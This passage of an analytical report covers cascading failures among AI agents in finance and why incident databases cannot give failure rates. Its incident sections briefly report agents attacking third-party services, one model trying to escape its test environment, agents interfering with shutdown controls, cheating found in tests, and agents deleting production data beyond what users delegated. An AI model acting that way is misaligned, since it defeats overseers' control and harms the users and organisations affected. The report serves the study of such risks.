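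Even when *R* is high, a failure can die out early. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) uses a standard model of a large network with random links, in which a failure either dies out early or reaches a large share *S* of the agents, where *S* = 1 − e^(−*RS*). If *R* is 1.5, *S* is about 58%, which is also the chance that a randomly placed first failure spreads that far. The other 42% of first failures die out early, so several failures that caused little harm are weak evidence that a network is safe.

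Sriram Nagaraj of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve Board, which governs the US central bank, wrote the monograph, a preliminary work dated August 2026. The views in it are their own, not the Federal Reserve's. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from any real market.

### A self-exciting process

The simple sum counts failures but doesn't include their timing. Nagaraj and Lee model the timing with a self-exciting process, also called a Hawkes process. Failures occur at a background rate, and each one raises the rate of further failures by an amount that fades over time. If each failure directly triggers an average of *R* others, and *R* is below 1, the long-run rate is the background rate divided by 1 − *R*. If *R* is 1 or more, the rate never becomes stable. At *R* = 0.9, two spontaneous failures a day would lead to a total of 20 a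 day.

Agents differ in how strongly they affect each other, so the full version replaces *R* with a table. Each entry is the average number of failures that a single failure at one agent directly triggers at another. The process is stable if the table's spectral radius, the factor by which successive rounds of failures eventually grow or shrink, is below 1.

Suppose each failure at a data supplier triggers, on average, two failures at a bank, and each failure at the bank triggers 0.3 at the supplier. A full trip from the supplier to the bank and back multiplies failures by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, which is less than 1, so the cascade dies out. One initial failure at the supplier leads to an average of 2.5 failures there, counting the original, and 5 at the bank. An investigator who measured only the link from supplier to bank would wrongly expect the failures to keep growing.

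In this model, dividing agents into isolated groups also limits how far failures spread. Suppose each failure triggers 1.5 others on average, spread evenly over all the agents. Splitting the agents into two equal groups removes half the links, so each failure triggers only 0.75 others. Cascades then average four failures in total instead of growing without limit. However, agents in different groups can no longer work together.

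Separating the agents' software may not be enough if they can still message each other. Nagaraj and Lee count technical links, such as shared tools, separately from messages that persuade another agent to act. Suppose a failing agent has a 10% chance of spreading its failure to each of six others through shared tools, and a 5% chance of spreading it to each of 12 others through messages. Each route alone causes an average of 0.6 further failures (*R* = 0.6), but together they cause 1.2. Adding the two figures assumes that the networks are independent and that an agent that fails by either route can spread the failure by both. Their monograph describes a compromised agent, but the same arithmetic applies to one that passes on an unintentional mistake.

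The main weakness of the self-exciting model is that it assumes a failure can only raise the risk of further failures, whereas Doug's warning to Mira lowered it. People also switch agents off or block requests once they notice a cascade, so *R* may then fall. But noticing may take several minutes, and fast agents can do most of the damage in that time.

### Whether agents follow the crowd

Traders sometimes ignore their own information and copy other traders, which economists call herding. Nagaraj and Lee summarise an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which language models played a herding game that earlier researchers had run with financial professionals. The models followed their private information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. They copied the crowd against that information in 0–9% of decisions, compared with roughly 20% for the professionals.

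This is encouraging, but the result depended on the models' instructions. When told to maximise profit, the models began to herd in situations where herding was profitable, and they also made more herding trades that lost money. A trading firm would presumably give its agents a similar instruction, so how models behave without one may be a poor guide to how those agents would trade. The experiment did not test whether agents defer to each other more during a crisis.

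Herding can be harmful even if every agent has a good reason to follow the others. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) notes that good behaviour by each part of a system need not produce a good result for the whole. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, trading agents in an electricity market herd and make prices volatile. The paper uses the scenario to identify possible risks.

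### Many agents with one weakness

Agents that never communicate can still fail together if they rely on the same model or service, because a fault in it can affect all of them. This shared dependence also limits how much safety a user gains by adding more agents.

Suppose *N* agents each estimate the price of a share, and their errors have the same variance σ², which measures how widely the errors spread. Let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' errors, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that the errors move in step. The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by *N*². There are *N* variances of σ² and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of ρσ², so:

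variance of the average = [*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ²]/*N*² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*]

As *N* grows, the second term in the last bracket shrinks towards zero and the first stays the same, so if ρ is positive, the variance never falls below ρσ². With a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 0.37σ² for ten agents and about 0.30σ² for a thousand. Even an unlimited number of agents would be no better than about 3.3 agents with independent errors.

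Voting has a similar limit. *The Six Sigma Agent* proposes making agents reliable through redundancy and consensus. Suppose five agents answer a question, the majority decides, and each agent is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 0.12% of the time. But if 1% of questions expose a shared flaw that makes all five agents wrong, and each agent's overall error rate is still 5%, the majority is wrong about 1.06% of the time, roughly nine times as often. Adding more agents with the same flaw cannot bring that rate below 1%. Voting still cuts the error rate from 5% to about 1%, but someone who assumed independent errors would badly overestimate its reliability.

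### The floor under extreme losses

Banks and their supervisors worry more about rare disasters than about ordinary variation. Nagaraj and Lee therefore use expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1% of days.

In one model, each agent's loss is the sum of a shared shock and an individual loss. The shock has size *M* and hits all the agents together with probability *p*. The individual losses are independent of one another and average μ. As the number of agents grows, the individual losses average out but the shock does not, so the expected shortfall per agent (the average loss in the worst 1 − τ share of cases) approaches *Mp*/(1 − τ) + μ.

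For example, suppose a shared fault costs each agent $100,000 and occurs on 0.5% of days, while other losses average $1,000 per agent per day. With a very large number of agents, the fault occurs on half of the worst 1% of days, so the average loss on those days is $51,000 per agent. Without the shared fault, it would approach $1,000. The average over all days is only $1,500 per agent, which would make the business look safe.

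The result assumes that the agents' other losses are independent and have finite variance, that the shock causes an average loss of *M* per agent, and that the shock is no more frequent than the worst cases under study. The most important number in the model, *p*, is also the hardest to estimate because, as Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge, an operator may have seen only one such shock in its entire history, or none.

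The paper concludes from this argument that monitoring cannot remove the danger of an irreversible shock, so operators have to take away the agents' ability to cause one or reduce the number of agents exposed to the same fault. In the model, halving the exposed share has the same effect as halving the extra harm that the shock causes.

This conclusion depends largely on the assumption that a reviewer cannot intercept an irreversible action. The assumption fits the PocketOS deletion, but engineers can often make such actions reversible, as Railway did afterwards by delaying deletions. The model therefore supports prevention, but it is a weaker argument against monitoring than it first appears.

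### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by nearly 1,000 points, then regained most of the later losses within minutes. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint report on the crash that September. The crash is confirmed and happened in ordinary trading, but its causes remain disputed.

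According to the regulators, a large investment fund used an automated program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Fast automated traders bought many of the contracts and then began selling them to each other. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

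The rapid trading created a feedback loop by raising the volume, which led the fund's program to sell faster, even though the higher volume did not mean more people wanted to buy. Each program followed a simple rule, and prices could collapse without any of them malfunctioning.

Common exposure also contributed to the crash, because many firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved sharply. A pause protects one firm from trading on bad data, but when many firms paused at once, few buyers were left, and some shares briefly traded for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from earlier levels.

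Regulators blamed the fund's program for the flash crash, but the exchange where the futures traded disputed this. Navinder Sarao, a British trader, later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing false orders to mislead other traders, including on the day of the crash. Deliberate manipulation may therefore have contributed, though researchers disagree about how much. Whatever started it, the crash is still good evidence that automated traders can amplify a disturbance within seconds.

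### Evidence about today's agents

The trading programs of 2010 followed fixed rules, while an agent built on a language model can read the news, write to other agents and change its plan. These abilities might make it less likely to keep selling at an absurd price, but they also give agents more ways to influence each other and make their behaviour harder to predict from their instructions.

The best evidence of a harmful chain of events among AI agents comes from OpenAI's tests, in which agents shared messages and some then attacked Hugging Face. Those agents all belonged to one developer, so the tests don't show failures spreading through a market. JPMorgan Chase's delayed transactions in November 2026 are not good evidence of agents disrupting finance, because the bank blamed a software bug.

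Investigators would struggle to trace a market disruption to agents from prices alone. Nagaraj and Lee explain that a hidden shared cause, a chain of failures and agents copying each other can all produce the same pattern in overall data. If 500 agents sell within the same minute, they may have received the same false news, reacted to each other's sales or shared a faulty model. An investigator would need records of who placed each order, which model the agent ran on and what it had read beforehand. Without these records, neither a sudden fall in prices nor the lack of a public attribution shows much about whether agents were responsible.

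Financial authorities were concerned about common exposure before most of the recent growth in agents. In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which co-ordinates the work of national regulators, said that dependence on a few AI suppliers could cause instability, as could similar behaviour by firms using similar models. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on the same models could take similar positions and make a shock worse. Both bodies were assessing what could happen, not reporting findings about a crash.

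Nagaraj and Lee go further and argue for limiting shared dependence on any one model before a problem occurs. A regulator could do this, but it has no measured value of *p* to help it decide how strict the limit should be. A strict limit could also push firms towards less capable models that make more mistakes of their own.

### Diversity, circuit breakers and human traders

Using different models lowers the correlation between agents' errors. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.6 between agents on the same model and 0.1 between agents on different ones. If all the agents use one model, the variance of their average error cannot fall below 0.6σ², where σ² is the variance of a single agent's error. If half of them switch to another model that is equally accurate, this floor drops to 0.35σ². Even if the second model's errors had twice the variance, the floor would be about 0.52σ², so adding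 a somewhat worse model can still make the group safer.

The benefit of using different models depends on whether they differ in ways that affect how the agents fail. Agents with different models can still read the same faulty data feed, or start to move together by responding to each other. Nagaraj and Lee show that the second effect is possible even if agents share no model or tool. In their mathematical model, each agent adds a fraction λ of the other agents' average loss to its own, which multiplies the overall average loss by 1/(1 − λ). If λ is 0.2 on a calm day and 0.8 in a crisis, the multiplier rises from 1.25 to 5 for all agents at once. Using different models would not prevent this, but having separate groups of agents that face separate conditions would. According to the monograph, the increase in λ during a crisis is an untested conjecture.

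Circuit breakers are rules that stop trading when prices move too far. The flash crash is good evidence for them, because prices on the futures exchange began to recover just after a five-second pause in trading there. The pause gave traders time to look at prices and place new orders. This kind of pause applies to everyone in the market, unlike individual firms' decisions to stop trading, which left fewer buyers.

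Circuit breakers, which pause trading, work less well if the failure continues outside the market. Stopping trade in a share does not correct a false report that agents keep passing to each other, and they may resume selling when trading restarts. Nor can it undo a payment that has already left the bank. Circuit breakers are therefore most useful against rapid feedback between traders, where a short delay is enough for information to reach them and prices to adjust.

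Human traders may limit a crash because they can recognise an absurd price and buy when programs are selling. They also act more slowly, which gives a cascade time to die out. But the professionals in the herding game copied the crowd more often than language models did, so replacing agents with people would not necessarily reduce herding. People who all consult the same AI model could also make the same mistake. Human traders offer the most protection when they have their own sources of information, the authority to overrule their agents and enough money to take the other side of the trade.

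## What incident records can and cannot count

In the herding game, researchers could calculate how often models copied the crowd because they had recorded every decision. Nobody has such a record for agents in everyday use. Several organisations collect published cases, but they don't know the total number of agent runs or deployments, so they can't calculate a failure rate. A list of 500 incidents could come from agents that fail once in 1,000 runs or once in 100 million.

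### How an event becomes a record

When a clinic's AI agent deletes a patient's file, the deletion enters an incident database only if someone notices it and publishes an account, and a curator then finds the account, separates it from other reports of the same event and labels it. Suppose agents caused 1,000 such deletions in a year. If people noticed 60% of them and published accounts of 5% of those, and curators found half of the accounts, the database would gain 15 records. If press interest raised the published share to 10%, it would gain 30, even though the number of deletions had not changed.

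Incidents can go unnoticed for months. OpenAI published four cases from tests it ran in June 2026, but it discovered three of them only in August or September, according to the Romanian article *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* in Financiarul. Other errors may never be discovered, such as an entry that an agent invents in a patient's file, because it looks like any other entry.

Companies have little reason to publish a failure they have already fixed. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study for the data security company Cyera, suggests that many firms keep quiet about leaked passwords if they contain the leak quickly. Published accounts are often late and lack important details. The security company Manifold Security examined 59 published incidents and found a median delay of 70 days before disclosure (IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure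 etiquette look like?*). Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version.

A company that publishes more can look worse than one that publishes less. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of the 24 cases METR took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, and three came from OpenAI. These counts are strong evidence that Anthropic's system cards describe individual cases, but only weak evidence that its agents misbehave more often. Another 18 cases came from METR's own tests, where staff had found more than 100 cases of cheating and picked the ones they thought most interesting.

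Curators are more likely to find an event that many journalists have covered. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page links 34 reports to a spying campaign in which, by Anthropic's account, a Chinese state-linked group used Claude Code. The database links two reports to the DataTalks.Club deletion, so curators had fewer chances to find it. Kumar and colleagues searched in English for their registry of agent incidents, so they may have missed events reported only in other languages.

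Labelling an incident can preserve an early mistake. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written entry in its incident monitor, describes a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. But an old copy was online for part of that time, and Railway later recovered the rest. A month later, Halamish and Tokarev still wrote that PocketOS had permanently lost some data. The OECD warns in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* that entries may contain errors and omissions. Another entry, *AI Agents Cause Security Incidents and Raise Corporate Risk Concerns* (2025), covers a vendor's survey rather than an event. In that survey, 80% of companies using agents reported unexpected behaviour.

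### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues describe these steps unusually well. To build the Agent Incident Registry, they searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and collected 602 candidates. They merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records in September 2026. They set aside another 52 leads because they could not retrieve a supporting source.

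Each record has at least one source and a word-for-word quotation from it. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a quotation proves only that somebody made a claim, and that the claim may be wrong in its details. One curator chose the labels and a second person checked all of them. Because the second person could see the curator's choices, the check could catch mistakes but could not measure how often two people would independently agree.

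Some of the 487 records describe an attack on an AI system, or a person acting on its output, rather than something an agent did. Others involve machines such as self-driving vehicles rather than generative models, which produce text or code. Excluding both groups leaves 336 records in which a generative agent acted, of which 81 (24%) involved realised harm.

The 24% share of records with realised harm mostly reflects the mix of records in the collection. It is not the chance that an agent will cause harm, or the share of agent failures that do. Of the 336 records, 242 describe research demonstrations or responsibly disclosed weaknesses, and only three of those involved realised harm. The other 94 describe attacks seen in the wild and failures with no adversary, and 78 of those involved realised harm. If researchers had published twice as many demonstrations and disclosures, with the same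 small share causing harm, the figure would have dropped to just under 15% even if agents behaved no better.

The share of records that involve realised harm also depends on which sources are included. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, the registry's own web page, says that counts "track who publishes, not who gets attacked." The largest source, the independent security research site embracethered.com, supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved realised harm. Removing them raises the share to 31%, and removing the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

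Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents and call this a conflict of interest. It could have affected which cases they looked for and how they labelled them. A correction process independent of the employer was not yet running when they finalized the data. But they also argue at length against reading their figures as a measure of risk, which a company trying to frighten customers would be unlikely to do, and readers can check the arithmetic against the published counts.

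### Why 8% and 54% do not show an effect of autonomy

The share of records with realised harm rises with autonomy, from 8% for both assistants and agents that need approval to 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. Replit's agent counts as semi-autonomous because it ran several damaging commands without approval, but within a task its user had given it. A program that continuously chooses and publishes posts without anyone checking them first counts as fully autonomous.

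Splitting the records by how they became public removes most of the pattern:

| Autonomy | Realised harm, all records | Attacks in the wild and no-adversary failures | Disclosed weaknesses and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Needs approval | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

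Among the records of attacks and of failures with no adversary, harm followed in 86% of those involving assistants, 77% of those involving semi-autonomous agents and 91% of those involving fully autonomous agents. The systems differ much more in how many of their records describe such attacks and failures, with only 8% for assistants compared with 56% for fully autonomous agents. Most of the assistants' records are security weaknesses that researchers found before anyone was known to have been harmed.

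Kumar and colleagues also recalculated the shares for their full catalogue as if each level of autonomy had the same mix of records. They got 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no steady rise. They caution against drawing conclusions from these figures too, because the approval group contains so few cases of actual failure or attack.

More autonomy could still be dangerous. When someone rejects an agent's bad action at an approval prompt, usually nobody publishes a report, so the registry contains few cases in which a control worked. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources give no information about whether a control held. To measure the effect of autonomy, researchers would need to know how many agents ran at each level of autonomy, or carry out the controlled comparison that Wang and colleagues propose.

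### From 3,754 records to 695

Wang and colleagues used two databases that cover AI in general. On 17 June 2026, AIAAIC, a repository of incidents and controversies involving AI and automation, had 2,249 records, and the AI Incident Database had 1,505. The combined total of 3,754 counts events that appear in both databases twice.

The researchers searched incident records for the names of 98 agent products, an "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. They found 979 records, or 950 without duplicates. After reading the linked reports, they excluded 255 more: 135 because the system did not meet their definition of a deployed agent, 52 because no actual failure or harm occurred, and 68 because the harm did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it. They based their 12 failure modes on the remaining 695 incidents.

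Wang and colleagues checked a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records that the searches had passed over and found 23 relevant incidents, or 8.2%. If the sample is typical, the searches missed about 2,775 × 23/280 = 228 relevant records. Sampling error alone puts the likely range at roughly 150 to 330. Adding 228 to the 695 already found gives 923, so the searches found about three-quarters of the estimated total. The number of missed events may be a little lower, because some of the missed records could describe the same event.

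The corpus is more useful because the study checked a sample of the records it left out, which few incident studies do. All 23 missed incidents fitted the existing failure modes, so the omissions affect counts of failures more than descriptions of the kinds of failure. However, the sample could reveal only incidents that were already in one of the databases.

### Estimating what both databases missed

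Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many fish in a second catch are marked. The same method, called capture–recapture, can estimate the number of incidents by treating two incident databases as the two catches.

Among incidents with "agent" in the title, Wang and colleagues compared 20 from AIAAIC with 16 from the AI Incident Database and found six in both. The second database therefore contained six of the first one's 20, or 30%. If it also contained 30% of all such incidents, its 16 imply a total of:

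20 × 16/6 ≈ 53

The two databases together contained 20 + 16 − 6 = 30 different incidents, so the estimate implies that about 23 more were in neither. Wang and colleagues did not make this calculation, but they used the small overlap to argue that neither database was enough on its own.

The method assumes that every incident has the same chance of entering a given database and that being in one database makes an incident no more likely to be in the other. Neither assumption holds, because both databases rely heavily on press reports. Widely reported incidents tend to enter both and obscure ones neither, so the overlap is larger than it would be by chance and the estimate of the total number of incidents is too low.

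The error can be large. Suppose there were 440 incidents, of which 40 received wide press coverage, and each database independently records 40% of those 40 but only 1% of the other 400. Each database would contain about 20 incidents, with an average of 6.4 appearing in both, and the formula would give about 62, a seventh of the true number. The formula cannot account for incidents that nobody published, because they have no chance of entering either database.

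Matching errors have the opposite effect. If one database has "agent" in an incident's title and the other has "Claude Code", a comparison of titles may miss the match, which makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high. There are so few matches that one more would reduce the estimate to 46, and one fewer would raise it to 64.

Applying the formula to all 979 records from the searches, with their 29 duplicates, gives more than 7,000 incidents. This is no more trustworthy than the figure of 53, because the databases have different rules about what to include and many of the 979 records did not concern agent failures. The small overlap is good evidence that both databases are incomplete, but we cannot use it to work out how incomplete they are.

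### Other counts and their units

Cyera's count started with 7,246 published records from September 2023 to May 2026. Halamish and Tokarev sorted them with Claude Opus 4.7, then reviewed the results by hand. They counted 344 cases of damage relevant to businesses, 188 of which involved no outside attacker.

These totals are hard to check. The study's three categories contain 59, 22 and 137 cases, which add up to 218 and match neither total. The study describes the 188 in one place as cases that caused direct harm without an attacker, and in another as cases that involved companies' production systems. Halamish and Tokarev also count three incidents in which an endless loop ran up a bill of $47,000, and some of these may be the same incident reported more than once. Cyera also has a commercial interest, since *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) promotes its Agent Guardian product.

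Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, and then a sharp rise from December. They reasonably connect the rise with the spread of coding agents. Agents opened more than four times as many pull requests on GitHub in March 2026 as in September 2025, so incidents could have quadrupled over those months even if the failure rate per pull request did not increase.

The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents since 2022, including deletions, break-ins, payments and interference with shutdown controls, according to ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (2026). Kumar and colleagues also start in 2022 but have 16 times as many records. The difference must come from which incidents each project looks for and accepts, because both cover the same world over nearly the same years.

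The Orca AI Incident Archive, another company's database, has 354 entries from December 2024 to September 2026. The Japanese article *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that only 127 of them involved confirmed harm, and that 70 concern policy and 85 concern research.

The largest figure comes from *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article that cites unnamed sources. They said that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating "tens of thousands" of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The incidents include both failed and successful attempts, in tests and in real use. In some of the tests, the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm outside the tests.

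Mills also reports that the companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. The incident rate would be 10% if 30,000 incidents came from 300,000 runs, but 1% if they came from 3 million. Nobody has published the incident count and the run count for the same set of runs. If the sources are right, the 30,000 figure is still a useful sign of how much remains unpublished.

OpenAI's figures use other units. Its public reporting page lists 19 incidents, according to Financiarul, but it counts its notices to outsiders by organisation. It began the notices with cases such as possible security breaches and service disruption (Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026)). The number of organisations notified can keep rising as OpenAI continues to search past records, even if its agents cause no new trouble.

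| Count | Number | What one unit is |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Incident Registry, Kumar and colleagues | 487 | An event, campaign or disclosed weakness, with or without harm |
| Wang and colleagues | 695 | A published failure between a deployed agent and the people using or encountering it |
| Cyera, Halamish and Tokarev | 344 | A case of damage that Cyera judged relevant to businesses |
| Orca archive, Mynavi News | 354 | An event, study, weakness, policy item or threat report |
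| Vienna database, ITWeb | 30 | An incident involving an autonomous agent |
| METR | 44 | An action clearly against the user's intention, partly chosen for interest |
| Axios, Mills | Tens of thousands | A problematic episode, successful or not, in a test or in real use |
| OpenAI's notices, TechSpot | Over 100 | An organisation that OpenAI notified |

The Hugging Face intrusion would produce very different counts in these units. The registry would list it as one record because it counts each campaign once, regardless of size. The intrusion could account for five notices, one to Hugging Face and one to each of the four other services where agents used outsiders' accounts. Counting each agent's participation separately would give about 700. Adding the totals in the table would count some events several times, and dividing one total by another would produce a meaningless number.

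### What would give a rate

According to the AI Incident Database, deaths per passenger mile in air travel have fallen 81-fold since 1970. This comparison needs a denominator, passenger miles, which a list of crashes alone doesn't provide. However, Kumar and colleagues point out that, according to NASA, reports to its voluntary aviation reporting system cannot show how often problems happen in total.

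For agents, the equivalent of passenger miles would be a log of every run, including those in which nothing went wrong. Some tests already have such a log and can give a rate, but it applies only to the conditions tested. AISI found unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, but Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* stresses that AISI had switched off safety filters. Mills reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs where Anthropic had set it a task that it could not complete without escaping.

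The choice of denominator can change which agent looks safer. Suppose one agent fails in 2 of 1,000 runs and makes 10 tool calls per run, while another fails in 4 of 1,000 runs and makes 100 calls per run. The second fails twice as often per run but a fifth as often per call. A clinic choosing an agent for a particular job would want the rate per completed job, while a hosting company worried about deletions might prefer the rate per call.

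Measuring a failure rate also requires a consistent definition of failure. The AI Incident Database accepts or rejects reports under rules that its editors add to as they meet new cases. This is sensible for a library of examples, but a rise in incidents over time may partly reflect changes in the rules. Definitions also differ between organisations. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, while the OECD calls them hazards. In October 2026, three US agencies introduced the term "control incident" for significant actions that highly capable agents take beyond their limits without anyone directing them to (Eurasia Review). The PocketOS case might count under one definition and not another, depending on whether the agent was capable enough and its limits were clear enough.

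With logs and a fixed definition of failure, a company could estimate its failure rate by having people check 10,000 randomly chosen runs. If they found 20 failures, the estimated rate would be 0.2%, with a likely range of about 0.13% to 0.31%. The main drawback is privacy, because the checkers would be reading customers' work. They would also miss failures that leave no trace in the log, such as an email meant for one patient named Martin that went to another.

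Random samples often miss rare disasters. If an agent destroyed a company's data once in 100,000 runs, a sample of 10,000 runs would contain no such case about 90% of the time. Mandatory reporting is better suited to finding these disasters because it would require companies to disclose serious failures they might prefer to keep quiet. Dividing the number of reported failures by the total number of runs would give a rate for serious failures that somebody noticed.

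Companies with a duty to report failures could look for them less carefully, particularly if each report brought bad publicity or a fine. They could also decide that a failure was a user's error and did not need reporting, as Amazon might have done with Kiro. A regulator could limit both problems by requiring companies to keep their logs and having outsiders check a random sample of unreported runs.

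## How agent failures are classified

An incident can be classified by its cause, the agent's faulty action, the breakdown between person and agent, or the harm. A company that records an incident as a user's error instead of an agent's failure has chosen which of these parts to classify. Suppose a clinic's agent emails medical records to the wrong one of two patients called Martin. The cause is an ambiguous name, and the faulty action is sending the email without checking the address. The breakdown is that the manager sees only a summary afterwards, and the harm is a loss of privacy. All four labels are correct, so two databases that agree on the facts could file the incident under different headings.

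*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, criticises many existing lists of agent failures for putting sources of risk, such as prompt injection, next to things that happen later, such as unauthorised access. Its own scheme labels each failure with one of 8 sources, one of 11 failure modes and one of 10 kinds of harm. The scheme was designed for a program that monitors agents, and it has not been used to sort past incidents.

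Separating risk sources, agent behaviour and real-world harms is sensible but difficult. *AgentDoG* treats unauthorised access as a real-world harm in one passage and as agent behaviour in another. Its list of risk sources also omits operators who carelessly give an agent too much access, so the misconfigured role in the AWS outage would have no obvious place in it.

### Twelve breakdowns between people and agents

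Wang and colleagues classify breakdowns between agents and the people who use or encounter them. They described what went wrong in 200 incidents, grouped similar descriptions, and revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds. They split a group when the people involved could have responded in different ways, and merged groups that described the same breakdown from different positions. They ended up with 12 failure modes in three stages and used these to classify all 695 incidents.

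| Stage | Failure mode | Incidents | At high autonomy | Coder agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role: people do not know that it is an AI, or whom it speaks for | 88 | 25 | 0.93 |
| During interaction | Unclear provenance: people cannot tell where information came from or who checked it | 224 | 40 | 0.92 |
| During interaction | Limited visibility: the user cannot tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 38 | 19 | 0.85 |
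| During interaction | Insufficient control: the user cannot easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 36 | 0.85 |
| During interaction | Boundary violation: the agent does more than the user understood they had delegated | 261 | 91 | 0.89 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected: nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 152 | 38 | 0.80 |
| When wrong | No timely intervention: the failure is visible, but too late to stop it | 60 | 54 | 0.91 |
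| When wrong | Intervention or handoff failure: an attempt to stop the agent does not work | 42 | 17 | 0.91 |
| When wrong | No effective repair: the people affected cannot undo or correct the result | 42 | 20 | 0.79 |
| Over time | Behavioural drift: the agent gradually moves away from its role or the user's wishes | 56 | 13 | 0.74 |
| Over time | Overextension of authority: permission given for one purpose carries over to others | 44 | 28 | 0.89 |
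| Over time | Unhealthy dependency: people rely on the agent for support or judgement they once supplied | 54 | 5 | 0.81 |

An incident can have several failure modes, and the 695 incidents carry 1,142 labels, about 1.6 each. For example, an agent from Lovable, whose product builds apps, wrote a login check that let in the people it should have blocked. Nobody noticed the flaw, and more than 170 apps went online with it. One exposed 18,697 user records. Wang and colleagues use this case to illustrate an undetected failure, but the users also had no way to undo the exposure. The case comes from ordinary use and rests largely on a security researcher's account.

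Two of the researchers labelled 139 incidents independently to test the definitions. The κ in the table is Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of incidents on which they agreed and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

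Correcting for chance agreement matters because most of the modes are rare. If both coders had applied "behavioural drift" at random to 8% of incidents, they would still have agreed about 85% of the time, because both would usually have left it off. At that frequency, the reported κ of 0.74 corresponds to agreement on about 96% of incidents. That is good, but in a sample of 139 the coders would still have disagreed about roughly five incidents, with only about 11 cases of drift in total. They had also helped to write the definitions, so outsiders might agree less often.

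All 12 failure modes appeared at both low and high autonomy. Wang and colleagues conclude that greater autonomy changes the form of a failure more often than its basic type. For example, "no effective repair" might mean that a low-autonomy chatbot keeps repeating a false claim about somebody, or that a high-autonomy agent has wiped a drive.

Categories broad enough to cover both of those events will probably turn up at every level of autonomy, so this finding is not very surprising. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they built the modes from a collection in which 453 of the 695 incidents had low autonomy, so the result partly reflects their method. They also define agents broadly enough to include voice assistants and Tesla's driver-assistance system. It may be more useful to compare how often each mode occurs at different levels. "No timely intervention" applies to 22% of the high-autonomy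 incidents and 1% of the others, which fits the idea that people have less time to react when an agent acts alone, although published incidents cannot prove it.

### The registry's separate fields

The twelve modes come from observed cases, and so does much of the Agent Incident Registry. But Kumar and colleagues also include weaknesses that nobody is known to have exploited, so they record several facts about each event separately. Four of their fields matter most here:

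- **Who acted.** The agent acted in 380 of the 487 records. In 69, the AI system was the target, and in 36, a person acted on its output. In the other two, somebody only drew a response out of the system.
- **How the event surfaced.** It may have been an attack seen in the wild, a failure with no adversary, a weakness that somebody disclosed responsibly or a research demonstration.
- **Trigger.** There are eight families, including prompt injection, a malicious component, misuse, and action by the agent with no adversary.
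- **Outcome.** The harm was either realised or only demonstrated as possible.

Kumar and colleagues mark even the first field as debatable in 113 records, nearly a quarter of the total. Among records in which the agent acted, the share with realised harm could be anywhere from 27% to 42%, depending on how those debatable cases are settled.

The first two values of the second field depend on whether there was an adversary, and the other two depend on who made the event public. A researcher's demonstration of an agent failing without an attacker would therefore fit two of the values. The separate trigger field largely solves this, since it can also record that a demonstration had no adversary.

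Recording triggers also helps people find gaps in tests. InjecAgent, a well-known set of security tests for agents, combines 17 tools with 62 attacks to make 1,054 cases, all of which rely on hostile instructions hidden in a tool's output. Kumar and colleagues matched the cases to three of the registry's 12 types of system, such as coding agents and browser agents. So an agent could pass every case and still delete a database, as PocketOS's agent did.

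### OWASP's list

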